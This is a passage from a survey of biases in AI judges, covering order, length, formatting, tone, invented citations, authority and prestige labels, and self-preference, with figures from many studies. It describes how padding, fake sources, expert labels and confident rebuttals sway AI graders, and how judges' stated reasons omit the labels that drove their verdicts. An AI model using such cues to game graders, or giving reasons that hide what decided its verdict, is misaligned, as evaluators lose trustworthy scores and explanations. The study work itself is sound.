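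The judges in that rerun seldom changed their verdicts on unchanged pairs, but verdicts can be less stable on harder pairs. When Jha swapped the order of the answers in the MultiPref comparisons, on which experts often disagreed, Qwen3.6-35B reversed its choice on 44.6% of the items, Qwen3.6-27B on 24.5% and Gemma 4 26B on 23.7%. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because Jha's judges also had to reply in a fixed format on a five-point scale, and the study has no repeat runs in the same order to compare with the swaps.

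The direction of the bias also varies. When Zhang and colleagues tested judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary in 794 of the 908 comparisons where order affected its choice. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it mostly chose the first answer.

### When randomizing the order is enough

Position bias is most harmful when one side always comes first. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of leaderboards that use AI judges, always showed a reference answer first and the candidate's answer second. It acknowledges that a position preference could have shifted the win rates, since it tested the reverse order on only two models, which clearly differed in quality. If the preference is equally strong in every comparison, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula, it changes every candidate's estimated strength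 by the same amount and their order stays the same. But the evaluator could still wrongly conclude that a candidate beats the reference.

In Wang and colleagues' data, with ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna-13B's win rate against ChatGPT was 2.5% or 82.5%, depending on the order of the answers. With a random order, it would average 42.5%. Randomizing is enough for a ranking if there are many comparisons and order decides only pairs on which people would split anyway.

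It can't recover information the judge failed to use. In the same study, three people also judged the answers to the 80 questions. With the answers in random order, ChatGPT's verdicts matched the majority human verdict on 44.4% of questions, with a kappa of 0.06, which is close to chance. GPT-4 reached 52.7% and a kappa of 0.24.

Lost information also makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose people prefer system X in 60% of comparisons, but order decides 40% of the judge's verdicts, spread evenly over all pairs. With a random order, X's measured win rate is

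0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%

X's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6, so the evaluator needs almost three times as many comparisons to detect it. Averaging also doesn't help a developer who uses each verdict separately, for example to label training data, because order still affects the individual labels.

Evaluators can judge every pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict, as Zheng and colleagues did. This doubles the number of calls and leaves fewer decisive results. They compared three AI judges with people on about 3,060 Chatbot Arena votes. The judge and the person both named a winner on 1,944 votes with GPT-4, 1,567 with GPT-3.5 and 1,475 with Claude-v1. The agreement rate without ties was similar for all three, so it did not show how often the weaker judges failed to decide.

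Recording a tie whenever the judge's choice changes with the order of the answers mixes those pairs with pairs the judge rated equal. Shi and colleagues note that this is practical but leaves the bias in place. Dropping the conflicting pairs can leave too little data. Reporting them separately from the judge's own ties at least shows how much of the result depended on order.

If a judge already runs several times per question, splitting the runs between the two orders requires no extra runs. Wang and colleagues compared six runs in one order with three runs in each order. Splitting the runs raised accuracy against the human majority from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. On 80 questions, these gains amount to only one or two more correct verdicts.

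## Experiments that change the length and style of the answers

To test for verbosity or style bias, an evaluator has to edit the answers. Unlike swapping their order, editing the answers may make them more or less useful to a reader.

### Four kinds of edit

Most experiments use one of four edits. The table applies each to the correct answer about autumn leaves.

| Edit | Example | How it could change the answer's quality |
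|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Add a paragraph that makes the same point in other words | Wastes time, or helps a reader who missed the point |
| Expansion | Spell out the explanation at greater length, with no new facts | Makes it easier to follow, or buries it |
| Formatting | Put the same sentences under a heading as bullet points | Makes it easier to scan, or breaks up the reasoning |
| Tone | Begin with "It is beyond dispute that" | Overstates how certain the claim is |

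Evaluators can partly separate the effect of style from that of correctness by polishing a wrong answer without fixing its error. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives instructions for two such edits. In one, a language model rewrites an incorrect answer to sound like an expert who is absolutely certain, without changing the claim or adding sources. In the other, it lays out a maths solution like a textbook, with labelled steps, and is told not to fix any errors. If the judge prefers the polished answer to a correct one, it is rewarding presentation.

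The effect of length is hard to isolate because longer answers usually contain more information. According to a 2024 analysis summarized in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' wordiness, longer answers win mainly because of this extra information. If so, part of a judge's preference for long answers is fair, and a test for length bias has to add words without adding information.

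### Padding with repeated content

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested AI judges with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 MT-bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges had correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so testing them only on identical answers would not have revealed the problem.

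KC used a cruder edit in 2026, adding copies of an answer's own sentences to its end. The judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, chose the padded answer in 3 of 40 verdicts in English (7.5%), 7 of 40 each in Arabic and Swahili, and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). The 40 verdicts in each language came from only ten original answers, so one or two unusual answers could explain much of the difference between languages. KC also combines several measures into a reliability score, but verbosity bias lowers this score only if the judge picks the padded answer more than half the time, so none of these results lowered it.

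A capable judge may easily spot repeated sentences. Wordy systems more often write what looks like a fuller explanation, so a test that expands the answers is closer to what they do than one that repeats sentences.

### Expansion and formatting in 375 controlled pairs

*Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study of bias corrections, tested five judges between April and June 2025 on 375 pairs of answers built to isolate individual biases. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the longer version to add elaboration but no new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. Another 50 pairs gave the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and they count as 100 of the 375 because the judges saw them in both orders. Another 25 paired a thorough answer with a version the researcher had cut to about 40% of its length. The remaining pairs tested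 position bias and self-preference.

The study calculates a bias score for each judge:

score = share of pairs where the judge picks the version with the feature − share where it picks the other version

Ties count towards neither share. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the judge has no overall preference. If a judge never calls a tie, a style score of 0.76 means it picks the markdown version 88% of the time and the prose version 12%.

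| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Picked the uncut answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

The study concludes that verbosity bias varies by model family, with Gemini and Llama preferring longer answers and Claude preferring shorter ones. The evidence for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is strong. Claude's score of −0.12 reflects a net difference of only six pairs. If Claude named a winner every time, it chose the longer answer 22 times and the shorter one 28 times, and 50 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The results show that some judges favour longer answers and others don't, but they are weak evidence that Claude prefers shorter ones.

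In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. The study corrected for this by scoring each pair by actual length, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer was the original rather than a padded version, so a judge that preferred it may have had a good reason. One summary passage still describes all five judges as preferring concise answers, which contradicts the study's tables.

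The cut answers tested whether judges recognize a more complete answer. All five usually did, but a judge that just picks the longer answer would also pass. The result is therefore some evidence that Claude and GPT-4o, which did not favour the longer answer in the expansion pairs, recognize completeness, but little evidence that Gemini and Llama do.

A judge's preference for length also depended on its prompt. When the prompt required step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score for length rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06.

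### Whether people also prefer the formatted answer

The preference for markdown was larger than the preference for length in every judge except Llama, and it depended heavily on the topic. Claude picked the markdown version every time in mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred plain prose in creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Each of these results is based on 20 comparisons. According to the study, headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, which would make some of the preference reasonable.

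The researcher and a volunteer each judged 30 of the formatting pairs without knowing which position held the markdown version. They chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts and agreed on 53% of the pairs, both close to chance. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

The figure for Llama understates its preference for markdown because Llama sometimes called a tie, which the two people never did. Excluding ties, Llama chose markdown in 22 of 23 verdicts. GPT-4o chose it in 16 of 28, or 57%, the same rate as the people. With only two people and 30 pairs, the margin of error is about 13 points, which is too small to explain the gap between the people and Gemini.

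Agreement rates would not reveal this bias, just as they did not reveal judge B's preference for longer answers in close pairs.

The effect on a ranking could be large. If ties count as half a win, a score of +0.40 moves the win rate of a markdown answer from 50% to 70% against a plain one with the same content. Suppose system X uses markdown in 60% of its answers and system Y in 20%. Among answers of equal quality, X gains

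20 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 8 points

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the gain is about 15 points. It would be smaller over a whole leaderboard, because formatting matters less when one answer is clearly better.

### How judges and people rate wordiness

Another way to study length is to ask judges directly how wordy an answer is. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 replies from 25 models to 20 everyday prompts. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on five traits, but no judge rated replies from its own developer's models. One trait, verbosity, covered unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same traits.

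Contreras averaged the verbosity ratings for each model and correlated them with the average word count of its replies. The correlation was 0.87 for the AI judges and 0.44 for the human raters. This suggests that the judges treat a long reply as verbose, while people also consider whether the extra words were wanted.

However, noise in the human ratings explains much of the gap. Each model's human score rested on a median of 37 ratings. When Contreras repeatedly split the ratings in half and compared the two sets of scores, the estimated reliability for verbosity was only 0.31, where 1 would mean no noise. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

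0.44 / √0.31 ≈ 0.79

With perfectly reliable human ratings, the two correlations might have been 0.79 and 0.87, a difference that 25 models could not establish.

The human ratings correlated almost as strongly with the number of disclaimers (0.41) as with word count (0.44), while the judges' ratings correlated much less with disclaimers (0.48) than with word count (0.87). Noise in the ratings would lower both human figures in the same proportion, so it can't explain why people gave the two features similar weight. The intervals around the human figures are wide, though, at roughly 0 to 0.7.

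These ratings measured wordiness, not quality, so a judge could recognize a long reply without preferring it. Contreras also had the judges rate how responsive each reply was, a trait closer to helpfulness. Those ratings correlated only weakly with length, formatting and exclamation marks, with no correlation above 0.16.

### The dispute over whether verbosity bias has faded

Norman and colleagues argue that verbosity bias has become much smaller since 2023. For each of 21 judges, they correlated the difference in length between two MT-bench answers with the judge's verdict. The correlation was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.010, and below 0.005 for 17 judges. If every pair had the same difference in length and the judge never called a tie, a correlation of 0.010 would mean that the longer answer won 50.5% of the time. The researchers advise evaluators to stop giving prominence to verbosity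 bias under standard pairwise prompts, but caution that they tested only one prompt and do not claim that the bias has gone.

The judges' ages can't explain why this result differs from that of the controlled pairs, because all five judges in the controlled-pair study were also among the 21. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 for longer answers on the expansion pairs, but its correlation on MT-bench was 0.001. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were +0.40 and 0.003. The difference must come mostly from how the two studies measured the bias.

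Norman and colleagues used natural answers, in which length and quality vary together, so the correlation between length and a judge's verdicts can hide a bias. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. An accurate judge with no bias picks the longer answer in 40. A second judge also gets those 40 right but wrongly picks the longer answer in 10 of the other 60. It picks the longer answer in half the pairs, so its verdicts don't correlate with length, and the biased judge looks less biased than the accurate one.

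*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, avoids this problem by measuring bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer should win minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one should. In the example, the unbiased judge scores 0. The biased judge is right on all 40 pairs that the longer answer should win and 50 of the 60 that the shorter one should, which gives a bias of 17 points towards longer answers. This measure can still mislead if the pairs that the shorter answer should win are harder for some other reason.

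The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length entirely would typically have a correlation about 0.02 away from zero by chance. The 21 judges saw the same pairs, so their results are not independent, but it is still odd that 17 of the correlations were below 0.005. The highest, GPT-4o-mini's 0.010, is about half the typical chance value.

A calculation error could have this effect. The audit showed every pair in both orders. If the software kept the original length difference for both orders but recorded the verdict by position, each consistent choice would count once in favour of length and once against it. The correlation would then be close to zero for any judge, biased or not. The published formula does not rule this out. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would let anyone check.

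The prompt is another possible explanation. All 21 judges received the same prompt, and GPT-4o's change from −0.04 to +0.26 on the expansion pairs shows that a different prompt can reveal a preference for length that the first did not.

Developers may also have trained newer models not to reward length. In the CALM rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, all five 2026 language models tended to switch away from an answer once it was padded, which is the opposite of verbosity bias. That may be an overcorrection, or a fair response if the padding made the answer less clear.

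Tests of reward models, which developers train to score answers, also found preferences in both directions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had a language model expand solutions to school maths problems to two to three times their original length, then measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution was concise | Accuracy when it was verbose |
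|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, which has the oldest design of the five models, was no better than chance when the correct solution was the concise one, which is consistent with a strong preference for length. The other four did worse when the correct solution was the verbose one. They may be biased against long solutions, or they may be worse at checking them.

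In the controlled tests, verbosity bias depends on the judge, the prompt and the kind of padding. GPT-4 in 2023 and Qwen2.5-7B in English rarely preferred answers padded with plain repetition, while Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro often preferred a fluent expansion. The evidence does not support a general claim that verbosity bias has faded.

### Confident and uncertain tone

A change of tone can alter a judge's verdict even when the facts stay the same. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges with epistemic markers, phrases that show how sure a writer is, such as "I'm certain" or "it may be". The markers did not affect whether an answer was correct, but most judges were biased against answers that contained them, especially those that expressed doubt.

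A judge that favors confident answers would penalize a system for admitting uncertainty. Suppose two systems give the same correct answer, one plainly and one with "I think". If the judge prefers the plain version, a developer who trains a model on its verdicts will teach the model to stop hedging, even when it is wrong. A reader might also prefer the plain version when the answer is correct, so a useful test would check whether the judge still rewards confidence when the system has good reason to doubt its answer.

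The 2024 judges are old, but the results for emotional rewrites in the CALM rerun suggest that tone still affects newer ones.

### Fluent wrong answers

A judge's preference for style matters more when it makes a wrong answer beat a correct one than when it decides between two equally good answers. *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where the worse answer is often the more attractive one. They picked the right answer between 66.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 83.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the strongest preference for markdown, while GPT-4o had the weakest and was right on only 73.4%. Five judges make this a weak comparison, but it suggests that a judge can use formatting to decide close pairs and still reject many attractive wrong answers.

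In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, judges did much worse on pairs where the more informative-looking answer was wrong. These pairs made up 32% of the original set, on which the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers removed other pairs until these made up 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

Those two results imply a very uneven judge. Suppose its accuracy was 66% at first and 52% after the change. It must then have been right on about 91% of the pairs where the more informative answer was correct, and on only 13% of the pairs where it was wrong:

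0.68 × 91% + 0.32 × 13% ≈ 66%

0.50 × 91% + 0.50 × 13% = 52%

The judge would look acceptable on the original set only because the more informative answer was usually the correct one.

Spotting errors in fluent text can require expert knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the longest answer, at more than 3,500 words, which contained contradictions and invented legal provisions. The human examiners warned that such text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model's grades differed substantially from the examiners' grades.

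Some judges give a fluent answer a high score even when they can't see what it answers. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about images from 1 to 10. They then replaced the question with blank text and the image with a black square, and measured how far each score fell as a share of the largest possible fall. A careful judge should then give a score near 1, because it has no basis for calling the answer correct.

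When judges scored answers without the question or image, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 99% of the maximum possible, and those of Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning by 92%. GPT-5.1's fell by only 20%, which would take an answer from 9 to 7.4. Some judges may have guessed the question from the answer, but they could not check the answer without the image. Reasoning before scoring helped all four models that Lee and colleagues tested both with and without it, making their scores fall further. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores fell by 89% with reasoning and 54% without.

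## Experiments that add authority or source labels

To test for authority bias, an evaluator can keep an answer the same to the letter and add a citation, a credential, a date or a statement of who wrote it. For the question about autumn leaves, the prompt might end like this:

> Answer A was written by a human expert in the field.
>
> Answer B was generated by an unknown source.

In a second request, the evaluator swaps the labels and changes nothing else. If the judge picks A under the first set of labels and B under the second, but its choice doesn't change when the same prompt is repeated, the labels caused the change in verdict.

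Unlike padding, a label doesn't change the answer's content, but it can be evidence of whether the answer is correct. Someone who can't check a claim about a medicine has some reason to trust a pharmacist over an anonymous writer, so a judge that follows a label is not always making a mistake.

### Invented citations

In an early experiment of this kind, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues (*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, 2024) added fake references to paired answers. They also tested rich formatting as a separate cue, and used both human and model judges. Ye and colleagues cite the study as evidence that invented citations can reduce a judge's accuracy.

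In their tests with CALM, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 invent sources for answers, such as a book with an author, year and page number. The table shows how often each judge kept its verdict after these sources were added, and how often it did so when it judged the unchanged answers again.

| Judge | Same verdict after a fake citation | Same verdict on re-run | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 |
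| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 |

The citation test used only 150 pairs, so a gap of 5 points or less could be due to chance. The rates also don't show whether a judge trusted the invented sources or penalized them. Web addresses changed fewer verdicts than quotations or book references did. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticizes artificially inserted cues like these as unrealistic.

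*The Judge Can Debias Itself* reports a harder test, in which a language model added invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers for 500 items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The right answers stayed plain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

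The wording of the answers changed too, so the experiment didn't test citations alone. But the researchers also built a version from TruthfulQA in which the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones hesitant. The same three judges were right 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time on that version. Difficult questions therefore can't explain most of the errors, and the invented sources probably caused them.

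Citations do not always make a model more likely to accept a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) combined true and false claims with real and invented citations in 220,564 prompts. It tested how seven models responded to the claims, not how they graded answers, but a judge faces a similar task when it checks a cited claim.

The models made the most errors when a true claim came with an invented citation, which raised the error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points over the same claims without a citation. The models may have rejected these claims because the citations looked unreliable. Khurana and colleagues instead describe the effect as authority overriding knowledge, but a model that relied on the citation would have accepted the claim, which was true. A judge that rejected claims because of unreliable citations would mark down correct answers, which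 is defensible if the evaluation covers references but not if it covers only correctness.

On false claims, invented citations reduced errors in three of the seven models, increased them in three, and had almost no effect on one.

### Expert, human, machine or unknown

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested the effect of labels that state who wrote an answer. They ran six judges on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations written by Reddit users, and on 100 pairs of creative texts from the LitBench benchmark. They swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

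The researchers measured how far each swap shifted the judge's choices. If a judge picked the first answer in 59 of 100 pairs when its author was labelled an expert, and in 41 when its source was labelled unknown, the shift would be 18 points. This is a net shift, so more than 18 verdicts may have changed. The table shows the shifts for GPT-4o, all in favour of the label named first.

| Labels on the two answers | Explanations | Creative texts |
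|---|---|---|
| Expert and unknown | 18 points | not reported |
| Human and unknown | 7 points | 14 points |
| Human and language model | 6 points | 16 points |
| Language model and unknown | 4 points | 4 points |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown, but only GPT-4o's results support placing the expert first. Some of the smaller shifts may be noise, since labels giving the author's gender produced shifts of up to 6 points in no consistent direction. The 18-point shift for an expert is well outside that range, as are the larger shifts on creative texts, where Gemma 3 27B favoured a human author over a language model by 45 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same kind of labels, reports the same order, but its judges were also GPT-4o and a Gemini model.

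### Why reading a judge's reasons is not enough

Each judge also had to give a short reason for its choice, and Marioriyad and colleagues counted how often the reason mentioned the label. Most judges never mentioned authorship labels, and none mentioned them in more than 2% of reasons on average. GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label that shifted its choices by 18 points.

Two judges did mention another kind of label, which dated the answer to 1950 or 2025. On the explanations, Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, yet the newer date still gained 37 points with Gemma and 32 with Qwen. On creative texts, their choices shifted by about 30 points, but Gemma never mentioned the date and Qwen did so in only 5% of its reasons.

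A judge's stated reason can also include a label that had little or no effect on its choice. On the explanations, 25% of Gemma's reasons and 46% of Qwen's referred to the author's ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their choices by only 0 and 3 points, respectively.

This limits what an auditor can learn from the judges' stated reasons. If GPT-4o praises every winning answer for its clarity and accuracy, the auditor can't tell which of those answers won because of the expert label. Qwen's reasons might lead the auditor to suspect an ethnic bias that does not appear in its verdicts. To measure a label's effect, the auditor has to swap the labels and compare the verdicts.

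The reply format may be part of the explanation, because the prompt asked the judge to choose first and then give a brief reason. A judge that reasons before choosing might mention the label more often, but the study did not test this.

In case studies by Ye and colleagues, by contrast, a judge openly praised answers for their citations, which were fake. In another case study, a judge raised its scores when told that an answer was a revision, but did not give that as a reason. A judge can list a citation among an answer's merits because it is part of the answer, whereas a note about the author has no obvious place in a comparison of correctness and clarity. Reading a judge's reasons may therefore reveal a preference for citations more easily than a preference for labels.

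### Prestige labels in paper review

Source labels could affect scientific reviewing, where some conferences have started to use language models as assistants. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They chose 25 papers from each of the conference's four decision categories, which ranged from rejection to selection for a talk, and removed details that could identify the authors. Then they added one sentence to the judge's instructions, attributing the paper to either a world-leading lab or a lesser-known institution.

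| Judge | Prestigious source | Lesser-known source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.21 | −0.85 |
| GPT 5.1 | +0.29 | −0.59 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.72 |

These are average changes on a scale from 0 to 10. The lesser-known label lowered the scores of 88% of the papers, and the penalty appeared in all four categories. The average penalty was about three times as large as the average gain. Wang and colleagues write that it was more than four times as large, but that is true only of Gemini.

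The experiment had no neutral label, so it can't show whether judges punish obscurity more than they reward prestige. If any added sentence about a paper's origin lowered its score by 0.235 points, the results would be the same with prestige raising scores by 0.485 points and obscurity lowering them by the same amount. Adding a neutral sentence, like the software engineer note in the CALM rerun, would test this. The gap of 0.97 points between the two labels doesn't depend on this assumption, so two equally good papers could still end up almost a full point apart.

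Wang and colleagues also replied to each review with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. The judges raised their scores for 81% of the papers and lowered none, for an average increase of 0.53 points.

Other evidence on prestige is mixed. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) gave models endorsements from people at four levels of expertise and found that their departures from their own reasoning often followed the endorser's level of expertise. Khurana and colleagues varied the rank of the journal in an invented citation and found no consistent effect in any of seven models. The results may differ because an endorsement supports a particular answer, while a journal's name only indicates where a supporting article supposedly appeared.

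### Notes that cast doubt on an answer

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, compared how favourable and unfavourable notes changed the scores of the same answers. Their main judge, Llama 3.1 8B, scored answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows how far each kind of note moved the average score, which was 5.84 without a note.

| Subject of the note | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
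|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers (bandwagon) | Most rated the answer highly | −0.46 | Few rated it highly | −1.56 |
| Author's identity (diversity) | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Sources (authority) | An invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
| Revision (refinement) | Professionally revised | +0.77 | AI output that no person has reviewed | −0.57 |

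Llama did not give higher scores to answers with invented references, but it gave lower scores to answers with a warning about missing sources. Favourable notes about earlier reviewers also lowered scores, perhaps because the praise looked like an attempt to influence the judge.

All seven judges in the study gave lower scores after unfavourable notes and rewrites. The average drop across seven kinds of change ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. The figures in the table come from one small model, and stronger judges may react less.

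The prompt design could also have increased the effect. The paper defines the judge's input as a question and an answer, but the prompts it prints have a space only for the answer. A judge that can't see the question has little basis for checking the answer, so it may rely more on the note.

The researchers then checked whether people reacted to the notes. For each of the four kinds in the table, three computer science graduate students compared 250 answers with and without the added text. They rated the changed version from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning the two were equally good. Average ratings for overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99.

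Xu and colleagues used an equivalence test because finding no significant difference does not prove that two things are the same. The sample may be too small to reveal a difference. They chose a margin of 0.30 points in advance, then ran one test to rule out a fall larger than that and another to rule out a larger rise. The tests ruled out both for all four kinds of note. The ratings of factual accuracy, logic and completeness gave the same result.

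Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's lower scores were an overreaction, not a response to a real difference in quality. This is stronger evidence than most perturbation tests offer, but the people and the judge did different tasks. The people saw both versions together and could see that the answer had not changed. The judge saw one version at a time, so it could use the note to estimate quality. A closer comparison would have given each person only one version of an answer and asked for a score from 1 to 10.

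A margin of 0.30 points on a 1-to-5 scale is 7.5% of the range, or about 0.68 points on a 1-to-10 scale. The judge's 0.57-point drop for unreviewed AI output would fit inside that margin. But people's actual ratings moved by no more than 0.04 points, so the gap between them and the judge is still large.

### Tracing the effect inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also studied the judge's activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes text. They worked mostly on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated parts of the analysis on Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. They used all seven kinds of change, including the four in the table.

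1. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word piece of the prompt, just before the judge gave its score, for answers with and without each change.
2. They plotted the activations. The original answers formed a tight cluster, and most changed answers lay far from it. The separation did not follow the scores or the subject of the questions.
3. They selected the answers whose scores had moved by at least 2 points and subtracted the original activations from the changed ones. The differences gave a direction for each kind of change. Related ways of estimating it agreed closely, and quite different ways agreed moderately.
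4. They added this direction to the activations of an original answer, and the judge scored it as if the unfavourable cue were there. When they subtracted the direction from the activations of a changed answer, the score returned to near its original level.
5. They repeated the experiment with random directions of the same length, which moved the scores at least ten times less. Directions taken from a different kind of cue had an effect between the two.
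6. They used the directions to predict which answers would lose at least 1 point because of a change, on three benchmarks that they had not used to find the directions.

Step 4, which researchers call steering, amounts to

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The prediction in step 6 had an AUC of 0.82, which means that given one answer that lost points unfairly and one that did not, the method gave the first a higher risk 82% of the time. Guessing would give 0.50, and a language model that only read the text scored about 0.63.

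A behavioural test can show that a note changes the score, but not how. The steering results suggest that the notes act through a fairly specific internal signal, since random disturbances of the same size had much less effect. Researchers can also measure this signal without relying on the judge's stated reasons. Once they have found the corresponding directions, they can flag a suspect verdict without creating a second version of the answer.

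Xu and colleagues point out that steering shows a direction is enough to change the score, but doesn't show that the judge normally uses that direction. For notes about earlier reviewers, they steered at layer 31 of a 32-layer model, close to where it produces the score. Part of the effect there may be a general push towards low scores, which would fit the partial effect of directions taken from other cues.

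Activations also cannot show that a reaction is unreasonable. A simple classifier could tell unfavourably changed answers from the originals almost perfectly, even when the score stayed the same, so a judge's activations can reflect a cue that does not bias its score. The method needs access to a model's internals, which companies do not offer for most commercial judges.

### When trusting a source is reasonable

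How much a label should count depends on how much more often it appears on right answers than on wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the label = odds before × P(label | right) / P(label | wrong)

Suppose a judge thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right. If experts wrote 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, an expert label triples the odds that the answer is right, which raises the chance to 75%. But if any system can call itself an expert, the label is as common on wrong answers as on right ones, so the chance stays at 50%.

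The labels in these experiments are useless as evidence because researchers assigned them without regard to the truth, but nothing in the judge's prompt indicates this. Preferring an answer labeled as an expert's may therefore be reasonable given the prompt and still produce a wrong result. None of these studies measured how often such labels are accurate in practice, so they can't show how much a label should change the judge's verdict.

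Trusting an expert label is harder to justify when the judge can check the answer itself. If a judge has worked through a calculation and gives the answer a 1% chance of being right, the same expert label should raise that chance only to about 3%. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review verdicts it had got wrong. The model typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased. Favoring an answer that the judge can identify as false is a bias, regardless of how much weight the citation deserved.

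A date label may matter for a medical explanation, since knowledge changes, but it has little to do with whether a story is well written. In Marioriyad and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Haiku still favoured creative texts dated 2025 over those dated 1950 by 71 points.

The rules of an evaluation can also exclude evidence that would be useful elsewhere. A famous lab may well produce better papers on average, but conferences that hide authors' names want reviewers to judge each paper on its own merits, so any effect of a prestige label there is a bias. The evaluator can remove such a label, but a citation inside an answer is harder to handle because it may support a claim that the judge needs to check.

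## Studies of whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is harder to test than authority bias because an evaluator can swap the labels on two answers but can't change which model wrote them. A judge that picks its own answer may be right, so the evaluator also needs an estimate of the answers' quality that does not come from the judge.

### Three ways to measure self-preference

The simplest measure is the own-win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own model's answer. If the judge compares its answer with those of J − 1 rivals on each of Q questions, then

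own-win rate = wins by the judge's own answer / (Q × (J − 1))

A judge may often choose its own answers because they are better. It may also be biased even if it rarely chooses them. For example, a weak model whose answers should win 10% of comparisons doubles its win rate if it chooses them in 20%.

The evaluator can also keep the answer the same and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had several judges rank the same set of answers, then calculated

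bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means that the model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. An excellent answer gets good ranks from everyone, so its quality cancels out. But a positive number means only that the model and the other judges disagree, and the others could be wrong.

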